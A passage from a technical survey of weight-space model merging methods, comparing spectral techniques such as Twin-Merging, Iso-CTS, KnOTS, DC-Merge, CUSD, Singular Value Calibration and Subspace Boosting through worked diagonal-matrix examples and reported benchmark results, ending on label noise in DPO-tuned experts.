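At run time, a small trained network called a router takes the shared expert's last-layer representation of the input and assigns each exclusive part a weight wₜ, where the weights sum to one. The model that processes the input is θ_shared + Σₜ wₜvₜ. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (2024) describes the same construction. The method thus uses SVD to compress the exclusive parts, not to determine what is shared.

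The shared expert contains a scaled copy of every update, so it includes task-specific parts as well as what the experts have in common. With λ = 0.5, the shared update in the running example is diag(3, 1, 0.5), and the exclusive parts are diag(0, 1, −0.5) for A and diag(0, −1, 0.5) for B. Direction 1 correctly drops out of both exclusive parts. But the largest direction in B's exclusive part, direction 2, only removes what A contributed to the shared expert. Truncation to rank one would keep that removal and discard the 0.5 that restores B's own direction 3.

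In tests by Lu and colleagues, Twin-Merging reached 96.1 percent of the separate experts' scores on eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa, while task arithmetic reached 67.8 percent. With exclusive parts of rank one, Twin-Merging reached 86.0 percent. On four tasks with Qwen-14B, it reached 102.4 percent of the experts' scores, against 96.6 for task arithmetic and 91.1 for the untuned model. Training the router took about three minutes, and inference took 275 seconds per thousand items instead of 236.

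These scores don't show that the method isolates common knowledge. Without truncation, a router that gives expert t a weight of one recovers that expert exactly, because θ_shared + (θₜ − θ_shared) = θₜ. Twin-Merging is therefore closer to choosing among compressed experts than to making one merged model. The shared expert does help, since the RoBERTa score fell from 96.1 to 85.9 when Lu and colleagues built the exclusive parts relative to the base model and added them to it instead. But this could be because a merged model is a better fallback than an untuned one when the router divides its weight among several experts.

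### Large updates that look common

Both methods take the common part from a combination of all the updates, but a direction can be large in that combination without being common. If T experts share a direction at size c, it has size Tc in the sum. A direction found in only one expert ranks higher if its size exceeds Tc.

Suppose the 2 in expert A's update becomes 20, so that A = diag(3, 20, 0), while B is still diag(3, 0, 1). The sum is diag(6, 20, 1). The table splits the energy of each direction into the experts' separate contributions and the cross terms, which measure how much the experts agree.

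| Direction | Size in A | Size in B | Size in the sum | Energy from separate experts | Energy from cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Direction 2 has 92 percent of the energy, all of it from A. With k = 1, Iso-CTS makes it the common subspace. After the projection, direction 1 is the largest in both remainders, so the method selects the one direction that the experts share as specific to A and again as specific to B. It doesn't select B's direction 3. That direction returns only because orthogonalization must replace the duplicate, and it is the only one left in three dimensions. In a wide layer, the replacement could be almost any remaining direction.

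The final update has size 8.67 in every direction, the mean of 20, 3 and 3, while Iso-C gives 9. One large expert has raised the scale for everything else, including a direction that had size 1 in B. Flattening gives common and task-specific directions the same size, so the wrong labels themselves do little harm to the merge, and good accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are right. The labels matter more to anyone who wants to protect, remove or interpret the common part.

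The alignment ratio doesn't reveal the problem either. Two output patterns are now enough to satisfy the 0.25 percent rule for the sum. A's ratio is 1, and B's is still 0.95, even though the only direction that distinguishes B is missing.

*Task Alignment* (2026) finds large differences in update size among vision experts trained on diverse tasks with different procedures, and the average update is skewed towards the largest. Adding one expert, for a task called Bedlam, reversed the ranking of the merging methods. In *DisTaC* (2025), one oversized task vector reduced the performance of every method compared, by as much as 14 percent. The standard vision benchmarks may therefore be an easy case for Iso-CTS if their experts were trained similarly and have updates of similar size.

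Rescaling the updates to equal energy before adding them sometimes makes the shared direction the largest in the sum. *Task Alignment* uses a baseline that shrinks every task vector to the size of the smallest. In the changed example, giving A and B equal energy makes direction 1 the largest again, at 1.10 to 0.99 in units of each expert's total size. But the updates diag(1, 4, 0) and diag(1, 0, 4) already have equal energy, and the shared direction is still the smallest in their sum, diag(2, 4, 4).

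Measuring how much each expert contributes to a direction is more reliable. The cross terms do this here, and methods based on the higher-order generalized SVD (HO-GSVD) do it by design. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for individual weights, using the variance across experts. The variance is positive for a change present in only one expert, which the paper calls one-sided drift, and zero for identical changes. In the example, it is 100 for direction 2 and zero for direction 1. However, the variance is also positive when experts change a weight in the same direction by different amounts, so a high value doesn't prove that a change is specific to one expert.

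## Comparing all experts in one shared basis

Measuring how much each expert contributes to a direction requires one set of directions for all the experts. Separate SVDs don't provide this, because each one's axes are fitted to a single update. In the running example, A's second direction is axis 2 and B's is axis 3, so comparing their second singular values would be meaningless.

Nearly identical updates can have very different singular directions, so matching each direction with its closest counterpart can hide what experts share. Suppose one expert's update is diag(3, 2) and another's has rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). Both have singular values 3 and 2, and the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.96. But the first matrix's singular directions are the coordinate axes, and the second's are (1, 1) and (1, −1), at 45 degrees to those axes. Comparing the directions one by one would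 make the experts seem to have little in common, although the two updates do almost the same thing. When singular values are close together, a small change to the matrix can rotate its singular directions a long way.

### KnOTS and low-rank adapters

KnOTS, the method from *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots*, puts all the experts' layer updates side by side in one wide matrix and takes a single SVD:

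[ΔW₁ | ΔW₂ | … | ΔW_T] = UΣ [V₁ᵀ | V₂ᵀ | … | V_Tᵀ]

Every expert now has the same output patterns U and the same singular values Σ. Expert i differs from the others only in its block Vᵢᵀ, and its update is ΔWᵢ = UΣVᵢᵀ. An existing rule such as TIES merges the blocks into one, and multiplying the merged block by UΣ gives the merged layer update.

The new axes don't change the result of task arithmetic, because adding the blocks and then multiplying by UΣ gives the same matrix as adding the updates. They affect only merging rules that treat some entries differently from others. In the earlier example where TIES damaged updates P and Q, KnOTS puts the two updates in different rows of their blocks, so each has zeros where the other is nonzero. No signs conflict, and TIES without trimming returns exactly P + Q.

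KnOTS was developed for LoRA experts, which are harder to merge than fully fine-tuned ones. The KnOTS paper passed the same inputs through different experts' updates and compared the outputs by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when two sets of activations have a similar structure. Fully fine-tuned experts scored very high and LoRA experts much lower. The suggested reason is that a rank-16 adapter can write to only 16 of a layer's 768 output dimensions, so each expert uses those that suit its own data, and two experts seldom use the same ones.

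Low rank can't be the whole explanation. KnOTS improved TIES by 6 points with adapters of rank 4, but also by 4 points with adapters of rank 768, which have no rank limit. The paper also reports that CKA rises sharply under KnOTS, but this is weak evidence for the shared axes. CKA doesn't change when the outputs are rotated, and the measurement under KnOTS used Vᵢᵀx in place of UΣVᵢᵀx, so the rise must come from leaving out the singular values.

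KnOTS improves accuracy modestly but consistently. For eight LoRA experts of ViT-B/32, TIES kept 63.7 percent of the experts' accuracy, the same as task arithmetic, and KnOTS raised this to 68.0. For ViT-L/14, it raised TIES from 75.2 to 78.2. For six Llama 3 8B experts trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it raised TIES from 90.0 to 92.9. Combined with DARE, KnOTS added less than one point in each test. In a harder test, the merged ViT-B/32 had to choose among all 748 labels of the eight datasets without knowing which dataset an image came from, and accuracy rose from 43.6 to 46.8 percent.

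Stacking the updates vertically instead gives the experts shared input patterns and separate output patterns. This version scored 65.4 on the ViT-B/32 test, 2.6 points below the standard one.

### DC-Merge

*DC-Merge* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) uses shared axes for both inputs and outputs. It orthogonalizes the experts' patterns as TSV-Merge does, which gives two matrices Ũ and Ṽ. It uses these new patterns only as coordinates, whereas TSV-Merge substitutes them for the experts' own. DC-Merge writes each update as a small matrix Mᵢ = ŨᵀΔWᵢṼ and merges the small matrices with TIES. It then sets to zero every entry that links one expert's directions to another's, and converts the result back.

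DC-Merge also evens out each expert's singular values before any of these steps, in the simplest version by replacing them with their mean. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight individual LoRA experts of ViT-B/32, seven kept at least 96 percent of their accuracy, and the other, trained on house numbers, kept 87 percent.

For these eight experts, DC-Merge reached 64.2 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 for Iso-CTS, 55.9 for KnOTS with TIES, and 87.8 for the separate experts. Its two main steps, evening out the values and using shared axes, contributed about equally. Task arithmetic reached 61.7 percent of the experts' accuracy (normalized accuracy). Evening out the values alone raised this to 69.1 percent, using shared axes alone raised it to 68.1, and doing both raised it to 73.8. With 20 fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 experts, DC-Merge reached 80.6 percent accuracy and Iso-CTS 78.1.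 Leaving out the zeroing step in that test lowered normalized accuracy by 10.6 points, so the shared axes alone are not enough with many experts.

The supplement to *DC-Merge* includes an example of why the axes of a plain sum are unreliable. It adds two rank-one updates of size 1 whose patterns are 84 degrees apart. The singular directions of the sum are more than 40 degrees from either pattern, while the shared axes are within about 3 degrees. However, the sum still maps the first pattern to within about 6 degrees of the correct output. The layer's behaviour changes much less than the axes do, so this mainly affects methods that attach meaning to the axes.

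### The higher-order generalized SVD

The higher-order generalized SVD (HO-GSVD) includes a definition of "common", whereas KnOTS and DC-Merge don't label any direction as common or task-specific. Ponnapalli, Saunders and colleagues (2011) developed it in *A Higher-Order Generalized Singular Value Decomposition for Comparison of Global mRNA Expression* to compare gene activity in two species of yeast and in humans. HO-GSVD factors each matrix as ΔWᵢ = UᵢΣᵢVᵀ, with the same input patterns V every time.

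To find V, the method computes Gᵢ = ΔWᵢᵀΔWᵢ for each matrix, which records how strongly the matrix responds to each input but not what it outputs. It then averages the quotients of these over all pairs:

S = average over pairs of ½(GᵢGⱼ⁻¹ + GⱼGᵢ⁻¹)

The eigenvectors of S are the shared input patterns. In the simplest case, where two experts have energies a and b along the same direction, the eigenvalue is ½(a/b + b/a). This is 1 if the energies are equal and grows as their ratio moves away from 1. Ponnapalli and colleagues prove that every eigenvalue of S is at least 1, and that an eigenvalue of exactly 1 means the direction has equal weight in every matrix. They define the common subspace as the span of the directions with eigenvalue 1.

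In the gene data, five of the 17 patterns nearly met this condition, and they followed the rise and fall of gene activity over the cell cycle. The researchers could check this result against earlier classifications of the genes, but no comparable record exists of which directions several fine-tuned models should share.

HO-GSVD's input patterns are generally not orthogonal, so they don't divide an update into independent parts. The method also requires every matrix to have full column rank, which low-rank adapters never have. *A Higher-Order Generalized Singular Value Decomposition for Rank Deficient Matrices* (Kempf, Goulart and Duncan, 2021) extends it to matrices without full rank, and *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) uses it to compare experts.

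### Common-Unique Subspace Decomposition

Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, adapt HO-GSVD to split each update before a merging rule is applied to it. Their method, Common-Unique Subspace Decomposition (CUSD), works as follows for one weight matrix:

1. Compute Gᵢ = ΔWᵢᵀΔWᵢ + 0.001·I for each expert and average the pairwise quotients. The small added term makes every Gᵢ invertible, whatever its rank.
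2. Average the result with its own transpose and take the eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ. The extra averaging puts them at right angles.
3. Measure each expert's size along each direction, σᵢₖ = ‖ΔWᵢvₖ‖, which is the square root of the expert's energy there.
4. Give each direction a dispersion score, the standard deviation of these sizes across the experts. Absolute scoring uses the sizes as they are, while relative scoring first divides them by their mean for that direction.
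5. Smooth the scores of all the directions into a density curve and look for valleys. The valley closest to the middle of the range becomes the threshold. Directions below it are common and the rest are "unique", the paper's word for task-specific. If there is no valley, every direction is common.
6. Split each update into Cᵢ = ΔWᵢP and Rᵢ = ΔWᵢ(I − P), where P projects onto the common directions.
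7. Merge the common parts with any rule F and add the unique parts at a separate strength β between 0 and 1:

ΔW_merged = F(C₁, …, C_T) + β(R₁ + … + R_T)

In step 6, Cᵢ and Rᵢ add up exactly to ΔWᵢ, and their inner product is zero. This would be true of any set of directions at right angles, so it doesn't show that the labels are meaningful. Wang and colleagues caution that unique directions are "not assumed to encode semantically exclusive features". "Unique" means only that one expert, or a few, account for most of the size along a direction.

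In the running example, the shared directions are again the coordinate axes.

| Direction | Size in A | Size in B | Eigenvalue | Absolute dispersion | Relative dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | about 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | about 500 | 0.5 | 1 |

Three scores are too few to produce a valley, so step 5 would label every direction as common. If we instead set the threshold to 0.25 by hand, direction 1 is common and the other two are unique under both kinds of scoring. Summing the common parts and halving the unique parts then gives diag(6, 2/2, 1/2) = diag(6, 1, 0.5). Direction 1 still has twice its original size because CUSD leaves the handling of the common part to F. Averaging the common parts and keeping the unique parts whole would give diag(3, 2, 1), which keeps every direction at the size it had in the experts that used it.

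CUSD handles an expert with an unusually large update better than Iso-CTS does. When the 2 in A becomes 20, direction 2 has an absolute dispersion of 10 and direction 1 still has zero, so direction 1, which is shared, is still labelled common. But direction 3 still has an absolute dispersion of 0.5, so any threshold between 0.5 and 10 labels it common too, even though A doesn't use it. Relative scoring avoids this mistake by giving direction 3 a score of 1.

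A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on size, not on what the experts output. If B's update were diag(−3, 0, 1), both experts would still have size 3 in direction 1, so its dispersion would be zero. CUSD would classify the direction as common, but summing the updates would cancel it completely. Two experts could therefore appear to agree even if they respond to the same input pattern in opposite ways, such as when one is trained to answer a kind of request and the other to refuse it.

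### What CUSD gains in tests

Wang and colleagues tested CUSD on 11 base models with four element-wise rules as F: task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and Consensus Merging. CUSD raised the score in 42 of the 44 combinations, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.3 points. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of the separate experts' performance.

| Base model | Task arithmetic | With CUSD | TIES | With CUSD |
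|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.8 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 94.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 58.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.5 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 92.0 | 94.8 | 91.1 | 95.3 |

The gains were about 5 to 22 points on the image models and the text encoder RoBERTa, but only about 0 to 4 points on the generative language models.

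Some of the larger gains, those for RoBERTa with task arithmetic, come entirely from one of the eight tasks, rating how similar two sentences are. The plain merge of RoBERTa-Base tended to rank similar pairs as dissimilar, and its ratings had a correlation of −56.8 with the correct ones. CUSD raised the correlation to 55.9. The other seven tasks lost an average of 1.8 points on RoBERTa-Base and 0.7 on RoBERTa-Large. The RoBERTa-Base loss came mainly from recognizing duplicate questions, where accuracy fell from 71.3 to 37.6 percent.

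The ViT-B/32 comparison also depends on the merging strength, λ. In the main test, task arithmetic reached 64.7 percent accuracy with λ = 0.4, and CUSD reached 76.5 percent. Task arithmetic improved to 70 percent with λ = 0.3, and CUSD reached 77.6 percent at its best setting. Tuning both methods therefore reduces the gap from about 12 points to less than 8, although Wang and colleagues tuned them on the test data.

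Much of the remaining gain may come from reducing a few very large directions rather than from finding directions that experts don't share. In one control, the researchers treated the same number of directions as unique but chose those with the most energy instead of the most dispersion. This choice gave about three quarters of CUSD's improvement over task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 and more than nine tenths of it on ViT-B/16. Choosing directions at random gave much lower accuracy. The two rules are bound to overlap under absolute scoring, because doubling every expert's size along a direction also doubles its dispersion.

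The best values of β give further reason to doubt the labels in image models. Fewer than 1 percent of directions in these models are labelled unique, and they hold roughly 12 to 20 percent of the energy. CUSD works best when it discards most or all of them. On ViT-B/32 with λ = 0.5, accuracy was 77.6 percent at β = 0 and 27.8 percent at β = 1. In the running example, by contrast, the unique directions were the ones worth keeping. If discarding the unique directions improves a merged image model's overall performance on the eight tasks, most of what it needs for those tasks must be in the part labelled common. That part can include many small directions that matter to only one expert, like direction 3 under absolute scoring.

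In the generative language models, by contrast, the unique part had between 17 and 81 percent of the energy. A β between about 0.2 and 0.5 usually worked best, so discarding the unique part entirely removed useful information. Wang and colleagues also found that many directions with low absolute dispersion in these models were small and dominated by a single task, so they used relative scoring for language models and absolute scoring for encoders. Relative scoring did better in six of eight comparisons on two language models, by at most 1.4 points, but absolute scoring did better in both comparisons that used task arithmetic. The best scoring method therefore depends on the merging rule as well as the model, even though the labels are supposed to describe only the experts.

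CUSD is also less useful with merging rules that already account for the matrix structure. Applying CUSD before ACE-Merging raised Gemma-2-2b from 93.7 to 98.6 percent of the experts' performance and Llama-3.2-3B from 61.9 to 63.3 percent. But it lowered ViT-B/16 from 96.4 to 94.7 percent and RoBERTa-Base from 85.6 to 81.1 percent.

Each language-model merge combined three experts, trained for code, mathematics and multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test experts trained for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Updates from those experts may be harder to separate because they can change responses to the same requests.

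## How common directions are counted several times in a merge

Adding experts together makes their common directions too large, because the sum includes a shared change once for every expert that has it. In the running example, experts A = diag(3, 2, 0) and B = diag(3, 0, 1) add up to diag(6, 2, 1), which doubles the direction they share. With eight such experts, its size would be 24. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* calls this spectral over-counting. Lowering the merging strength doesn't solve the problem, since it also shrinks the directions that only one expert uses.

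The interference score used with TSV-Merge doesn't show whether updates are over-counted, because it uses absolute values. Crisostomi points out that identical output patterns have an inner product of 1 and opposite ones have −1. The score is the same in both cases, although summing doubles identical updates and cancels opposite ones.

### The projection coefficient

*When Shared Knowledge Hurts* uses a measure that separates doubling from cancellation. For one weight matrix, let M be the sum of T experts' layer updates, and let one of its singular directions have output pattern u, input pattern v and singular value σ. Expert i's response along u is

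aᵢ = uᵀΔWᵢ

Expert i's response is a row of numbers, one for each input of the layer. Multiplying it by an input vector x gives the amount of u that expert i's update adds to the output. The merged response, a, is the sum of the experts' responses. It also equals uᵀM = σvᵀ, so its length is σ.

Projecting the merged response onto expert i's own response gives sᵢaᵢ, where

sᵢ = ⟨a, aᵢ⟩ / ‖aᵢ‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. Since a = a₁ + … + a_T, expert i's own term contributes ‖aᵢ‖²/‖aᵢ‖² = 1, and the rest comes from the other experts:

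sᵢ = 1 + (sum of ⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩ over all other experts j) / ‖aᵢ‖²

This is the paper's lemma. A coefficient of 1 means the merge preserves expert i's response at its original size. The coefficient is above 1 if the other experts strengthen the response on balance, and below 1 if they weaken it. If all T experts have the same response, each has a coefficient of T. If B's update were diag(−3, 0, 1), CUSD would label direction 1 common, but both experts would have a coefficient of 0 along it.

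If sᵢ is positive, the size that best preserves expert i's response is σ/sᵢ, so a coefficient sᵢ above 1 means that the merged direction is too large for that expert. If sᵢ is zero or negative, the best size is zero.

In a merge of eight image experts, the inner products between different experts' responses were mostly positive and largest in the top few directions. Other merging methods produced similar inflation and also left some directions too small.

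Some of this pattern would appear even without shared knowledge. The top direction of a sum has the largest combined response, so it tends to be one where the updates happen to agree. Over a complete set of output patterns, the inner products for two experts add up to the dot product of their updates. If this dot product is close to zero, positive overlap in the top directions must come with negative overlap elsewhere. Comparing the experts' updates with random ones that have the same singular values would show how much of the overlap comes from training.

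A high coefficient also doesn't prove that the extra size is harmful. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* cautions that overlap alone doesn't show whether experts compete for a direction or benefit from sharing it. To find out, we have to shrink the direction and check whether the merged model improves.

### Singular Value Calibration

Singular Value Calibration (SVC), the correction proposed in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, needs the experts' weights but no data or training. It starts from a merged update produced by any method:

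1. Take the SVD of the merged update.
2. For each output pattern u, compute every expert's response and the merged response.
3. Compute each expert's coefficient sᵢ.
4. Replace every coefficient below a floor f with f. (The paper writes the floor as α.)
5. Divide the number of experts by the sum of these coefficients to get a multiplier, γ = T / (max(f, s₁) + … + max(f, s_T)).
6. Multiply the singular value by γ, leave both patterns unchanged, and rebuild the matrix.

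With f = 1, γ is never above 1, so SVC only suppresses directions. A lower floor f lets it also enlarge directions that the merge has made too small. The default is 1/T, except with TSV-Merge, where the researchers used 1. FusionBench's *Singular Value Calibration* documents a software implementation that sets the default to 0.1 and leaves biases and normalization weights unchanged. Calibrating a model with 7 billion parameters took four to nine minutes.

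In the running example, both experts have a coefficient of 6 × 3/3² = 2 along direction 1, so γ is one half. Expert B has no response along direction 2, so its coefficient there is 0/0, a case the lemma excludes. We can set this coefficient to zero by convention, so that the floor replaces it.

| Direction | Size in the sum | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Calibrated size, f = 1 | Calibrated size, f = 1/2 |
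|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | no response | 2 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1 | no response | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

Suppression-only calibration therefore returns diag(3, 2, 1), where every direction has the same size as in the experts that used it. The default floor for two experts, 1/2, also enlarges the task-specific directions by a third. Leaving out experts with no response would give diag(3, 2, 1) with either floor.

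The default makes more sense when the starting point is an average. The average of A and B is diag(3, 1, 0.5). Direction 1 already has a coefficient of 1, while directions 2 and 3 each have a coefficient of 1/2 for the expert that uses them. With f = 1/2, SVC doubles directions 2 and 3 and again returns diag(3, 2, 1).

SVC can't recover everything a merge loses. Wang and colleagues object that some spectral methods repair the merged update only after interference has occurred. If two experts' changes cancel completely, the singular value is zero, and no multiplier can restore them.

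### Experts that use a shared direction unequally

Suppose a shared direction has size 3 in one expert and 1 in another. The sum has size 4, so the coefficients are 4/3 and 4. The calibrated size is 1.5, the harmonic mean of the sizes that suit the two experts, 3 and 1. In general, when no coefficient is below the floor, SVC sets each direction's size to the harmonic mean of the sizes that suit the experts, which is closer to the smaller ones.

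This can nearly erase a direction that matters to one expert. If B's update had size 0.1 along direction 2 instead of zero, its coefficient there would be 21. SVC would then shrink the direction from 2.1 to 0.19, although the right size for A is 2. With no response from B, suppression-only calibration leaves the direction at 2. The paper describes its averaging as conservative because it mainly weakens directions where many experts have high coefficients, but here one very high coefficient is enough to weaken one. Responses in trained networks rarely line up this exactly, so the effect is probably milder there.

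The user can also calibrate for one chosen expert by setting γ = 1/max(f, sᵢ). The paper calls favouring one task in this way "preference optimization", which is unrelated to training on human preferences. In tests on the eight image tasks, targeting a task usually improved that task most. Related tasks sometimes improved too, while very different ones could get worse.

### Results on vision tasks

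The table gives SVC's mean accuracy in percent on ViT-B/32.

| Merging method | 8 tasks | With SVC | 14 tasks | With SVC | 20 tasks | With SVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 68.9 | 81.9 | 46.4 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| TSV-Merge | 84.0 | 84.8 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Iso-C | 83.1 | 84.6 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.4 | 85.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |

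SVC improves task arithmetic by 13 points on eight tasks but hardly at all on 20, even though over-counting should get worse as experts are added. The gain of nearly 17 points on 14 tasks starts from a poor baseline, because task arithmetic scored 10 points below the base model, which suggests that it added the updates too strongly. The same is true of the largest gain in the paper, 19 points on 14 tasks with ViT-L/14.

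SVC changes the overall scale of a merge as well as the balance between directions. Doubling the merged update doubles every coefficient and halves every multiplier, so the result stays the same unless the floor applies. Correcting the scale alone can improve a merge. For experts whose updates are vectors instead of matrices, SVC used one multiplier per layer, which changes only the length of each layer's update. The average over 11 language tasks still rose from 53.5 percent with task arithmetic to 65.8 percent. Tuning the strength of task arithmetic separately for each set of tasks would show how much of the gain in vision comes from correcting the balance between directions.

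The floor also seems to matter more than the theory implies. Iso-C differs from task arithmetic's plain sum only in the sizes of the singular directions. Without a floor, SVC would replace both sets of sizes with the same new values, so the two methods should end up with the same matrices. But after calibration, task arithmetic scored 61.2 percent on 20 tasks and Iso-C scored 75.9 percent. The floor must explain this gap, unless the gap comes from the biases and other parameters that SVC doesn't change. In a separate test, a floor of 1 consistently improved accuracy, while lower floors sometimes reduced it.

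### Input patterns instead of output patterns

SVC compares the experts along the output patterns of the merged update. The researchers tested this choice with a version that uses the input patterns and measures each expert by ΔWᵢv. On eight tasks with ViT-B/32, this version lowered the accuracy of task arithmetic from 68.9 to 64.9 percent and that of TIES from 72.6 to 65.7, whereas the standard version raised TIES to 80.0. It made no difference to TSV-Merge and lowered Iso-C by one point. It did about as well as the standard version only with Iso-CTS, where it reached 85.5 percent.

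The paper's explanation is that an output-side response describes what an expert does with every possible input, while the input-side version tests the expert on a single pattern, which may mix several experts' patterns. This explanation is incomplete, because the lemma works equally well with inputs and outputs exchanged, and the merged output patterns are mixtures too. The difference must therefore come from how trained updates are structured.

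KnOTS also did better with shared output patterns. CUSD uses input patterns successfully, but it derives them from the separate experts rather than from their sum.

### Rank collapse and Subspace Boosting

*Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* describes a related effect, rank collapse, in which a few directions increasingly dominate the merged update as experts are added. It measures this by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. In one 768-dimensional component of ViT-B/16, single experts had a stable rank of about 25. When 14 experts were merged by task arithmetic, TIES or Consensus Merging, the stable rank was below 5.

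Over-counting can produce this collapse. Suppose each expert has one shared direction and one direction of its own, all orthogonal and equal in size. In a single expert, the shared direction has half the energy, and the stable rank is 2. Summing T experts makes the shared direction T times as large, so its energy grows with T², while the combined energy of the other directions grows only with T. With 14 experts, the shared direction has 93 percent of the energy, and the stable rank is 1.07.

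The task-specific directions collapse only relative to the shared direction, because they are still in the sum at their original sizes. They shrink in absolute terms when the user lowers the merging strength to limit the size of the shared direction.

The researchers' measurements fit this account. The largest singular value was about 0.05 in a merge of four experts and 0.20 in a merge of 20, a fourfold increase for five times as many experts. The value would grow fivefold if all the experts shared the top direction equally, and a little more than twofold if their updates were random and unrelated. But a few experts with unusually large updates could have the same effect, and the stable rank of the sum doesn't show which explanation is right.

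The remedy, Subspace Boosting, raises the small directions instead of lowering the large ones:

1. Take the SVD of the merged update.
2. Add up the singular values from the largest down until they reach a chosen share β of their total.
3. Raise all the smaller singular values to the size of the last one counted, and rebuild the matrix.

With β = 0, Subspace Boosting raises every singular value to the largest one, so diag(6, 2, 1) becomes diag(6, 6, 6). Iso-C turns the same matrix into diag(3, 3, 3), so the two methods then differ only in the scale of each layer. In tests of boosting after task arithmetic, β = 0 gave the best accuracy in seven of nine settings, so most of the evidence for Subspace Boosting is also evidence for flattening the singular values.

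On ViT-B/32, boosting raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 69.7 to 83.1 percent with eight experts, from 65.0 to 75.8 with 14, and from 60.3 to 66.4 with 20. Adding LiNeS, which scales each layer's update according to its depth, raised the 20-expert score to 77.2, slightly above TSV-Merge's 76.7 in the same tests. LiNeS without boosting reached only 63.4. The gain from combining them suggests that boosting leaves some layers at the wrong scale. Accuracy still falls as experts are added, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so rank collapse is at most part of the problem.

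Boosting uses only the merged update, while SVC also uses the separate experts, which matters when one expert has an unusually large update. If A is diag(3, 20, 0) and B is diag(3, 0, 1), the sum is diag(6, 20, 1), and boosting with β = 0 raises the 6 and the 1 to 20. Suppression-only SVC returns diag(3, 20, 1), reducing the shared direction from 6 to 3 and leaving the others unchanged. It doesn't address the possibility that A's large direction interferes with B.

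### Plain addition against spectral methods on Llama-2-7B

*When Shared Knowledge Hurts* also tested SVC on two language experts, the mathematics model WizardMath-7B and the alignment model Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained with demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers measured mathematical ability with GSM8K and instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers.

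| Merging method | AlpacaEval | With SVC | GSM8K | With SVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49.1 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 52.2 |
| TIES | 47.8 | 49.2 | 45.0 | 48.1 |
| DARE | 46.5 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| TSV-Merge | 41.7 | 47.3 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Iso-C | 50.0 | 58.9 | 42.0 | 51.4 |
| Iso-CTS | 43.8 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 48.0 |

Before calibration, TSV-Merge and Iso-CTS scored 7.4 and 5.3 points below task arithmetic (plain addition) on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. On eight image classification tasks in the same paper, they scored 15.1 and 12.5 points above it.

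TSV-Merge had the best GSM8K score, 5.8 points above task arithmetic, so it seems to have preserved more of the mathematics expert at the expense of the chat model. Iso-CTS did worse than task arithmetic on both tests. Iso-C was ahead on AlpacaEval by less than a point, which sampling error could easily explain. These results are mixed and cover only one pair of experts, so they don't show that spectral methods are worse for language models in general.

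At least part of TSV-Merge's loss on AlpacaEval came from directions that were too large, not from directions it had discarded. With this method, SVC had a floor of 1, so it could only shrink directions. Shrinking them raised the AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 47.3 and left the GSM8K score unchanged. Even after calibration, TSV-Merge scored lower on AlpacaEval than uncalibrated task arithmetic.

The larger study of public Llama 3 and Qwen3 experts, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, also found that TSV-Merge did worse than plain addition (task arithmetic). Averaged over four base models, TSV-Merge scored 1.41 points below the base with two experts and 2.36 points below with all 12. Task arithmetic scored almost the same as the base with two experts and above it with all 12.

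Subspace Boosting was harmful in small merges. Applied after task arithmetic, it scored 4.52 points below the base with two experts. With 12 experts it scored 1.07 points above the base, almost the same as task arithmetic alone. According to the study, the gain with 12 experts came from task arithmetic, and the results show only that boosting does no harm in large merges. If rank collapse were the main obstacle for these experts, boosting should have helped most in the largest merges.

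## Preference-tuned models: accumulated noise and unequal ranks

Most of the experts in the tests so far learned from examples with a correct answer, such as the name of a traffic sign or the solution to an equation. For preference data, a person or another language model instead picks the better of two answers, and some of the picks are mistaken or inconsistent. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that this undermines the usual split of parameter changes into shared and task-specific ones, which leaves no place for changes that are errors.

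They claim that errors in preference data produce outliers, a small number of unusually large weight changes, which accumulate as more models are merged. They also claim that layers differ so much in structure that no fixed rank suits them all.

The DPO loss gives some reason to worry about label errors. Each pair pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to S(−β(r_preferred − r_rejected)), which is the probability the model being trained assigns to the label being wrong. Suppose the model has learned the true preferences well enough to favour the better answer by a margin of 2 (in units of β times r). A correctly labelled pair then pushes with strength 0.12 and a mislabelled one with strength 0.88. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, they supply 45 percent of the total push. In practice the margins vary and some of the pushes cancel, but DPO clearly gives more influence to pairs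 that contradict what the model has already learned.

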